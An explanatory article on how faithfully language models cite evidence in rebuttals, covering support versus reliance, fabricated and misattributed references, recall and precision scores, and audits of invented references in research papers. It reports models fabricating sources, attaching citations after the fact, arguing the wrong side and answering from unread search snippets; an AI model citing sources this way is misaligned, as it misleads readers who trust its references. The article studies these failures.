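# Faithfulness of evidence citation in machine-written rebuttals

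## What a sourced rebuttal is and how its citations can fail

A sourced rebuttal is a text that argues against a claim and cites evidence for its own statements. Lawyers, scholars and journalists have long written them, and language models now write them too, in debates, court filings, fact-checks and everyday conversations. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Prediction alone doesn't involve looking anything up, so many systems add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model before or while it writes. A model can produce citations with or without RAG, and readers usually can't tell a bad citation from a good one without opening the source.

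### Ways to attack a claim

A rebuttal, or counter-argument, is a text written to show that a given claim is false, unproven or badly argued. Argumentation theorists define the term more narrowly. In *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, Walton (2009) defines a rebuttal as an argument meant to show that an earlier argument is defective. Asking a critical question is not generally a rebuttal, and a rebuttal is a refutation only if it succeeds and the other side has to give up its argument.

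Logic textbooks commonly list three targets for a rebuttal: a premise, the conclusion, and the step between them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken) illustrates all three with one story. Someone argues that John was in London this morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. A witness, Jan, reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks the premise that John was in the park. The arguer answers that a jogger saw John in the park. His presence there is now a conclusion drawn from a sighting, and Jan's testimony attacks that conclusion. Jan then turns out to be a friend of John, who is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that same morning. This attacks the step from "Jan reported it" to "it happened".

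What a source can prove depends on which part of an argument the rebuttal attacks. Records of the friendship would fully support a sentence about Jan's motive to lie, but John might still have been in Amsterdam. Walton discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which learning that a red lamp is shining on an object removes the reason for calling it red, though it may still be red. A writer who cites this kind of evidence and then declares the claim false has drawn a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

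Walton adds a fourth, procedural line of attack, which is to object that an argument, even a sound one, is irrelevant to the question in dispute. Rebuttals can be irrelevant too, and machine-written ones sometimes fail to oppose the opinion at all. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) gave several language models opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, with snippets of evidence from Wikipedia and the press, and asked for counter-arguments. Google's PaLM 2 argued for the opinion instead of against it in about a tenth of cases. A model can also argue from something other than the evidence it is given. In response to the opinion that parents who refuse to vaccinate a child should sign a form accepting accountability if the child dies, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo began by saying that the exact cause of a child's illness or death is not always easy to determine. That is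 a reasonable objection to inferring blame from refusal, but it comes from neither of the two snippets shown beside the reply in the paper.

### Support, factual accuracy and reliance

Readers normally assume that a cited source exists, can be found from the details given, and backs the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", which adds the expectation that the statement came from that source. Backing and provenance are separate properties, but Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had been using "attribution" for both. They reserve "corroborative" for sources that back an output and "contributive" for training documents that influenced the model to produce it.

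A source supports the statement that cites it if the source, read in context, backs that statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual test, which is whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The hearer first has to work out what s means in context. In the paper's example, a system answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old", which in context means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this, even though it never states his age at the release, because the hearer can calculate it from the two dates.

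Factual accuracy is whether a statement is true, whatever its citation. Reliance is whether the model used the cited source to produce the statement or attached it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the capital of Germany to separate support from reliance, and the example also works for accuracy. If a model writes that the capital is Berlin and cites a nonexistent atlas, the statement is accurate but has no support. If it writes Bonn and cites a travel website containing the same mistake, the source supports a false statement. A model may also produce "Berlin" from its training and then search its documents for one that agrees. The statement is then accurate and supported, but the model did not rely on the source, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Conversely, a model can draw on a document and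 cite it for a statement that the document does not contain.

A post-rationalized citation can look identical to one the model relied on, so finding it takes an experiment. Khan and Bhuyan had a small open model answer questions from five passages, with one citation at the end of every sentence. They then copied four consecutive words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and ran the question again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model had named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger passage was still there. Roughly one in seven citations moved this way on Wikipedia-based questions. The model had evidently chosen these citations by matching words, not by where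 the answer came from. A citation that doesn't move may still be post-rationalized, because the model may have answered from memory and then picked a suitable passage.

A faithful citation points to a real source that supports the statement it accompanies. Wallat and colleagues use the term more strictly, also requiring that the model relied on the source when it produced the statement. Leaving out reliance makes faithfulness easier to check, because anyone with access to the source can confirm that it exists and supports the statement, whereas reliance depends on what happened inside the model.

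### Kinds of citation failure

A fabricated source is a cited paper, court case, report or page that does not exist. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found fabricated references in about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

This category has no sharp boundary, because models also introduce errors into references to real works. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue, so they no longer described the paper, while others had a single wrong field. A wrong page number is a nuisance, but a wrong identifier can leave a reader unable to find a real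 paper. Invented and corrupted references also appear together. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's hand-coding of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 had corrupted details, and the other seven fell into three rarer types.

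Misattribution means citing a real source for something that is not in it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted these errors into nine categories, including a catch-all "other", and found published cases of the remaining eight. Some errors concern a detail, such as a wrong name or a standard technical term garbled into nonsense. One paper gave the share of patients lost before treatment as 32 percent, but the figure in the source is 23 percent. Another reported that a certain receptor was absent from the guts of laboratory mice, though the source reports it there, most abundantly in the colon.

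Other categories concern scope. A writer over-generalizes by turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media, and can also make a general finding too narrow or too definite. One research team justified using three focus groups by saying that recent publications recommended that number. The cited work was only a count of the focus groups in 220 papers, which ranged from 1 to 96, and it contained no recommendation. Its authors later checked 205 articles that referred to it and found that about half had turned the description into advice.

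The source may also cover only part of the sentence, or none of it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a statement about organic materials in electronic devices that cited a study of moth pheromones. That study had collected thousands of stray citations because of a fault in the system that resolves article identifiers. Deciding which category a citation belongs to takes judgment. On the larger of two samples, which had 49 citations, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

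A sound statement can also have citations that are real but insufficient. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", the answer is wrong and no citations could fix it. If the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the document about the capital, the answer is correct, but the reader cannot verify it from the citations alone. Only the second case is a citation failure, so counting the two together would wrongly attribute some answering errors to citation.

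### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores summarize how well a text cites. Both definitions come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need evidence

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Recall falls when statements are uncited or poorly supported, and precision falls when citations are bad. A system that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang treat every statement about the outside world as needing evidence, even an obvious one such as "the Pope is Catholic". They exempt little except a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

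A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count toward precision. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one source for the heart and another for cholesterol. Neither supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count. A partly supporting citation does not count if all the sentence's citations together still fail to support it, or if another citation already supports it in full.

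The scores also depend on what is counted. Liu, Zhang and Liang count sentences, while others count atomic claims, the smallest pieces of a sentence that can be true or false on their own. The cycling sentence contains two. The number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, called its information density, determines how much work a full check would take. Human annotators made the judgments in the 2023 study, but researchers now often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades text.

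### A worked example

The town and all the sources in this example are hypothetical. Someone claims that the town's new 30 km/h speed limit has made its streets no safer, and a model answers in five sentences with six citations.

| Sentence in the rebuttal | Hypothetical source | Does the source support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collisions in the town fell by a fifth. | A: a police report that does not exist | No |
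| 2. Drivers now travel more slowly. | B: a real council report that counts vehicles and contains nothing on speed | No |
| 3. The hospital treated half as many injured pedestrians. | C: a hospital report with that figure | Yes |
| 4. Other towns that lowered their limits had fewer collisions. | D: a study that found a drop only where towns also built speed bumps | Only with the qualifier |
| 5. More children now walk to school. | E: a school survey that recorded the rise | Yes |
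| | F: a study of bus fares | No |

Sentences 3 and 5 have full support, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40 percent. Only two of the six citations, C and E, support their sentences, so citation precision is 2/6, or 33 percent. D counts toward neither score because sentence 4 has no other citation to supply what D lacks. An invented police report and a bus-fare study lower the scores by the same amount, although most readers would think far worse of the invention.

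The model could raise its precision to 2/4 by deleting the markers for A and B, without making any statement better supported. Restoring the qualifier in sentence 4 would be a real improvement, because D fully supports "Other towns that lowered their limits and built speed bumps had fewer collisions." The scores would then rise to 3/5 and 3/6. But if the town in question built no speed bumps, the corrected sentence does much less to answer the claim. Unlike a mistyped year, a dropped qualifier often makes a rebuttal stronger.

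Now suppose that C is unreliable because the hospital changed how it records injuries halfway through the year, and the real number of injured pedestrians hardly moved. Sentence 3 is then false. Yet "According to C, the hospital treated half as many injured pedestrians" is still correct, so C still supports sentence 3, and recall and precision stay at 2/5 and 2/6. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test, for other measures to assess. Similarly, sentence 1 would still count as unsupported even if collisions really had fallen by a fifth.

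Judging the rebuttal therefore means answering six questions. If the answer to the first is "no", the others don't need to be asked about that citation. Otherwise, the rebuttal can fail any of the later ones independently of the rest.

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the statement, with its qualifiers intact?
3. Did the model rely on it? The school survey may have prompted sentence 5, or the model may have found it afterwards, and the text would read the same.
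4. Is it representative of the evidence? Study D could be the only one of ten to have found any drop.
5. Is it reliable?
6. Does it answer the claim at issue? More children may be walking to school because a bus route closed, which would tell nobody whether the streets are safer.

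## How a model invents sources when it writes from memory

A model that writes without search generates a reference the same way it generates any other text, by prediction, and nothing checks the result against a catalog of real publications.

### How a reference takes shape

Suppose a user disputes a claim about programming courses and asks for a study. The model begins with an author, and the most likely names are those that often appear in text on the topic. It then predicts title words that fit both the names and the request. The title makes some conferences and journals more likely, and the venue narrows the plausible years and page numbers. Each part fits the ones before it, but the full reference may not match any real publication. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, add that references are particularly easy to imitate because they follow rigid templates.

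Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, print an example from a 2025 paper on computing education. The reference credits "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly" with "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", on pages 36 to 42 of the 2020 proceedings of SIGCSE, the field's main conference. The proceedings are real, and Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher in the field who helped carry out the audit. But no article in the proceedings starts on page 36, no publication has that title, and "et al." appears in the middle of a person's name. Another reference in the same paper has a real title with the wrong year and three wrong authors.

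Chat software usually picks among likely continuations partly at random, so an invented detail tends to change when the user asks again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three chatbots gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong. Real references vary less between answers. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the references returned most often were to famous papers, while the invented ones mostly changed from run to run.

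### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues argue that some invention follows from statistics, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The proof starts by relating writing to judging. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. In the simplest version, the two kinds of error are related as follows:

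Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The division matters little when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one correct one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output clear the probability threshold. Training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misjudges close to half of the statements. Doubling that rate gives nearly one, so nearly every birthday the model writes will be wrong.

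Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has no information about from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a training set concern people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further such statements would concern people who are not in it at all. The model has no information about those people, but it has learned that such sentences end in a date. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, apart from corrections that shrink as the training set grows. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and their opening example of the problem was references to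 nonexistent articles.

The singleton bound applies less well to references than to birthdays. A report mentioned in only one thesis is like a birthday mentioned in only one obituary, but most published papers appear repeatedly, on the publisher's site, in databases and in the reference lists of later work. The bound doesn't imply that a model must get these papers wrong, so invented sources in well-documented fields need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues list several, including models that fit the data poorly and mistakes copied from the training text.

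Still, the measurements are consistent with the argument. Xu and colleagues found no matching publication for 28 percent of the references that models dated to 2000 and 99 percent of those dated to 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect mentions, and many of the newest came out after the models' training data ended.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Invention is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and wrote "I don't know" in response to everything else. The question is why assistants still guess even after developers train them further, partly to reduce false statements.

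Their answer is that tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate such a reply below a fair answer with invented details.

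"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. At a threshold of 90 percent, an error loses nine points. An answer that is 60 percent likely to be right then scores 0.6 − (0.4 × 9) = −3 on average, which is worse than saying "I don't know". An answer that is 95 percent likely to be right scores 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 on average, which is better.

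The incentive is real, but it is unclear how much of the invention it explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Users create a similar pressure when they ask for a set number of sources. In an audit described below, Naser (2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*) told models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident exist. A model that can recall only six has to break one of these instructions.

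### Familiar names

A model could avoid many inventions if its internal state indicated when a subject was unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into components that people can more easily interpret. The inputs were names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

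Some components in the middle layers activated almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, the film title *12 Angry Men* activated a "known" component, while "20 Angry Men" activated an "unknown" one. "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" produced the same contrast.

These components also affect the model's behavior. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline to answer almost all of them, while removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer instead of declining. For example, the altered model supplied false details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown when asked a question that the unmodified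 model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about it, which may lead it to invent references. Asked for a paper by a famous researcher, it could recognize the name, not refuse, and then give a plausible title because it doesn't know a real one. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test references, so this is an extrapolation. It is consistent with a result in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of nonexistent references in research papers. When the names in those references matched real people, the people had published 69 percent more than authors in comparable real references. But prominent researchers' names are also more common in training text, which could produce the same result without any effect on refusals.

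### How often models invent references

Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models, without search, about 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI. Their answers contained 69,557 references, of which 29,028 (42 percent) had no match in three scholarly databases. The share without a match ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

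Many of the unmatched references were probably real papers cited with incorrect details. Under a looser matching rule, the range falls to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent, and the overall rate to about 17 percent. The looser rule seems reasonable, because a web search confirmed 71 of 75 sampled references that it accepted and the stricter rule rejected. However, the rate for references written purely from memory may be higher than the overall rate, because some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of papers and asked the model to choose five, and those choices may be included in the total.

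All ten models did worse when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most influential papers on a topic. They also did worse in structural engineering, where half of the references had no match, than in AI, where about a quarter had none. Naser attributes both patterns to how much text about the papers was available for training.

Naser also tested prompts that explicitly told the models not to cite any papers, and the models produced no references in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't measure how often a model adds sources of its own accord when a user just asks it to argue a point.

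Newer models were not always better. Among small models, the share of unmatched references fell from 45.3 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 11.4 percent with GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8 percent with Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent with Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini also gave about half as many references as most of the other models. Naser suggests that its training may have taught it to cite only when confident. That would fit the argument about grading, though the data can't confirm this explanation.

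Xu and colleagues asked 13 larger models for blocks of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references they could read had no matching title. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of unmatched references at 14 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 22 percent, GPT-5 at 51 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59 percent. Tencent's small Hunyuan model had the highest rate, at 95 percent. These rates combine runs with and without web search, because search made no consistent difference.

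A model's fabrication rate varies from task to task. In Naser's audit, 29 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1's references were unmatched, compared with 14 percent in Xu's. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was lower in Naser's audit, at 34 percent compared with 46 percent in Xu's. The two audits differed in subject, wording, number of references requested and matching rule. Details of a prompt can also have a large effect. In one of the 40 areas, every reference from xAI's Grok 4 was invalid, mostly because the model had combined parts of example papers in the prompt.

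### What search changes

Other tests found much less outright invention when models could search, but their tasks were different. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic entries of real papers, only 1.8 percent of fields were fabricated and 10.1 percent were missing, but only 50.9 percent of entries were correct in every field. Accuracy per field fell from 93 percent for highly cited papers to 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026, so the models evidently still relied on memory. The task was easier than writing a rebuttal, because the user had already picked a paper that exists.

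When models choose their own sources on the web, they sometimes cite addresses that don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts an address as hallucinated if it doesn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. By this measure, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses cited by ten systems had probably never existed, although some may have been real pages that the archive missed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for most of that difference, at 13.3 percent, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 percent. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, every dead address was also missing from the archive, which suggests that the models made those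 addresses up, since an outdated search index would have returned some pages that once existed.

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve. They tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed, though its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. Their test was informal, and its result contrasts with the 51 percent that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5. Some of the difference may come from Xu and colleagues asking for long lists, which push a model past the papers it can recall. The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since released stronger models, and these rates may not hold for those.

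### Whether a rebuttal raises the risk

Someone who asks for a sourced rebuttal has already decided what the evidence should show, whereas an open question such as "What is known about speed limits and collisions?" lets the model mention whichever studies it can recall. In the rebuttal, the model might write "Lower limits reduced collisions in small towns" and then have to supply a source for that claim. If its training text contained a well-known study with that result, the reference may well be real. But if the only such study is obscure, or if none exists, the most likely continuation is still a reference, with a title that fits the sentence.

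A rebuttal of a common myth could contain fewer invented sources than a neutral summary of an obscure topic. People often ask for rebuttals of popular claims, such as those about vaccines or climate change, which have large and much-cited literatures. Models do seem to invent fewer references on familiar topics. Naser describes an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

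A model is plausibly more likely to invent sources when it writes a rebuttal, but none of the tests described in this section measured this, because none varied the side that the model had to argue. The researchers asked for papers on a topic or for the details of a known paper. A direct test would have one model defend each claim in a set, rebut it and neutrally summarize the evidence on it, with the same number of references each time. The set would need to include claims with plenty of published support on both sides, to separate the effect of the assigned side from the effect of missing evidence.

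### Invented references in published research

Fabrication rates in the laboratory don't measure how many invented sources reach readers, since authors can check a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues looked for invented sources that remained among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

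They searched for every title in large scholarly databases, then checked Google Scholar for the ones they hadn't found. A missing title doesn't prove invention, because databases have gaps and software misreads references. So the team used the rate of unmatched titles before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess. If, say, 15 references in every 1,000 were unmatched before ChatGPT and 19 are unmatched now, the team would attribute four in every 1,000 to language models but couldn't identify which four.

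The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. From these figures, the team estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Most of the estimate comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a random tenth of recent papers.

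An excess over a baseline could have causes other than language models, such as a change in what researchers cite or in what databases cover. The evidence for a link to language models is that papers whose abstracts had more of the word patterns typical of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, and the same was true of whole subfields. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because they ignored real titles with false details and covered only part of the literature. They also found that most of the growth was in papers with a few bad references among many good ones, while papers in which at least half of the references were unmatched became only slightly more common.

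Moderation and peer review stopped relatively few of the invented references. The 30,981 rejected arXiv manuscripts available to the team contained more nonexistent references than the accepted ones, but 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references in submissions still passed moderation and appeared on the site. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so this figure reflects what they look for more than how hard the inventions are to spot. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, where 85.3 percent of the invented references remained.

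Smaller audits, in which people checked the suspicious references by hand, also found increases.

| Audit | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Papers with an invalid reference at eight AI and security conferences | 0.89% (average for 2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | References whose titles did not exist at the cited location, at four high-performance computing conferences | 0 (2021) | 38 (2025) |
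| Denny and colleagues | References with verifiably false details at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 3 (2025) | 17 (2026) |

The counts aren't comparable because Denny and colleagues required proof that some detail was false, whereas Bienz and colleagues included reworded titles of real papers. Bad references are also older than chatbots, as the earlier figures in Xu's audit show. A security paper from 2022, published before ChatGPT's release, cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr" that is not in that conference's proceedings. So nobody can prove that a model wrote any particular bad reference. All four conferences in Bienz's audit required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no author disclosed using it to generate citations.

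A reference in these published papers is far less likely to be invented than one a model supplies on request, partly because many of the papers' references never came from a model and partly because authors remove some of the invented ones. When someone pastes a chatbot's rebuttal into an online argument, its references don't get even that check.

Invented sources cited in published papers can also mislead readers who look them up. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues traced one nonexistent conference paper to ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a manuscript. Someone had posted a text with that title on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, so a reader who searched for the title would have found it, though the text had empty figures and bullet points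 in place of paragraphs.

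## How rebuttals are written from retrieved evidence

A model that can search can cite real documents instead of inventing them. A typical system looks for weak points in the claim, turns them into search queries, ranks the passages that come back, drafts a reply and attaches citations. Each step depends on the one before it, so a model can report its passages accurately and still produce a bad rebuttal because it searched for the wrong thing.

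### Early systems

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, and in February 2019 the system debated preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it built its speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles. The software retrieved sentences that were likely to contain arguments, ranked them, and classified each one as for or against the motion. To prepare its rebuttals, it listed claims the opponent might make, then checked which of them came up in the opponent's speech. It answered those with evidence that mentioned similar concepts and appeared to take the other side. Much of its evidence consisted of sentences people had already written, so the system had little scope to invent findings. But it could still put a sentence on the wrong side, or use it against a claim that the sentence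 didn't answer.

*Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization* (Hua, Hu and Wang, 2019) introduced CANDELA, a system that wrote its own sentences to rebut posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. It made a query from each sufficiently long sentence in a post and searched 12 million articles from Wikipedia and four news organizations. It ranked the passages it found by the key phrases they shared with the post, discarded any that supported the post's position, and passed the rest to a neural network that planned and wrote the reply.

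Three judges compared replies to 40 posts and ranked the human reply best in about 76 percent of evaluations. CANDELA came first in 3.3 percent and the unedited top search result in 17.5 percent, so writing was clearly the weak step. One comparison model given the same kind of retrieved material wrote that "men and women are not 39.5 % of the pay gap". Current models rarely write nonsense like this, which makes their errors with evidence harder to notice.

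### From the claim to a draft

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes one such pipeline. Given a claim and a side to argue, a model decides whether it needs to search and, if so, writes two to four queries. It lists the claim's main points and, for longer arguments, the premises, unstated assumptions and logical gaps. Another prompt has the model infer what the audience probably believes and values. The model then plans two to four subtopics, searches again for those that need evidence, writes the argument and revises it.

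One of Hu's examples is a rebuttal of "Hate speech is free speech". The search found that US law has no general exception for hate speech, that people exposed to hate speech report more anxiety and depression, and that Germany, the UK and France criminalize incitement to hatred. If the claim is about US law, the first finding supports it and the other two don't contradict it. If it is about what the law should be, the evidence of harm becomes relevant. Even if all three findings were cited accurately, whether they rebut the claim would depend on how the system had interpreted it.

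Interpretation also matters when a system doesn't search at all. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer tweets from an existing collection that labels each tweet's concerns, such as side effects, politics or rushed development. One tweet claimed that a vaccine could only have arrived so quickly if the virus was man-made. When the model was given only the tweet, its reply attributed the speed to earlier research, global collaboration and new vaccine technology. When the prompt also described the tweet's two concerns, conspiracy and haste, the reply added clinical trials and review by the US drug regulator. Dhanuka and colleagues conclude, partly from a survey in which four people, two of them vaccine-hesitant, compared pairs of replies to 100 tweets, that the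 labels made replies more effective. But the method includes no retrieval or citation, so a doubtful reader has no sources to check.

Querying, ranking and filtering can each introduce errors. CANDELA searches with one query per sentence, so it can't find evidence against an assumption that the post leaves unstated. A query that presupposes its answer tends to return pages that support that answer. Ranking by shared words can favor a passage about the right topic but the wrong country or decade. CANDELA's filter also removed evidence for the original claim, so the writing model couldn't use it to qualify the reply.

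Details also disappear between the search results and the draft. Hu prompts the model for two to five "concrete, usable factual claims" from the retrieved snippets and gives the pattern "Studies show X% of Y do Z". Findings written this way lose their authors, dates and conditions. In another prompt, Hu tells the writing model to leave out a reference list, so readers can't easily recover those details. Hu acknowledges that the finished arguments can contain inaccurate claims. The worst failures, Hu reports, occur when the assigned side contradicts the empirical consensus, because revision can't supply evidence that doesn't exist.

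Models also answer from the short excerpts on a search results page without opening any of the results. Walters, Chen and Toni tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), using 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited PayPal's website, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. In a rebuttal, the same error would lead the model to contradict someone who had correctly named Lores.

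Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of its searches. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models identical search results. Answers based only on excerpts were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. Citations also contradicted the answer more often when the answer was based only on excerpts, at 6.4 percent compared with 2.3 percent.

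The models chose which pages to open, so these differences could partly reflect the questions. A more controlled test suggests that reading does help. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant page itself, it endorsed outdated claims about athletes in 14 of 50 cases, but it endorsed none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a small model, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues examined such failures by giving models a prompt that mentioned an old football club and included a page naming the new one. In Qwen3 8B, the new club ranked higher partway through the layers, but the old one ranked higher in the last few. Overall, search still raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and stronger ones may read more accurately.

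### Whether the reply uses the evidence

Verma and colleagues studied this with Counterfire, a collection of 32,000 counter-arguments. Most came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2 and the open model Koala, which were given evidence found by CANDELA's search. When replies were compared with the evidence, the three original models scored between 0.72 and 0.73 on BERTScore, which compares meaning, but only between 0.31 and 0.36 on a measure of shared words. The researchers concluded that the models paraphrased the evidence well, but replies that were merely on the same topic as the evidence could also produce such scores. The researchers assumed that the search had worked perfectly, so the scores don't measure the quality of the evidence.

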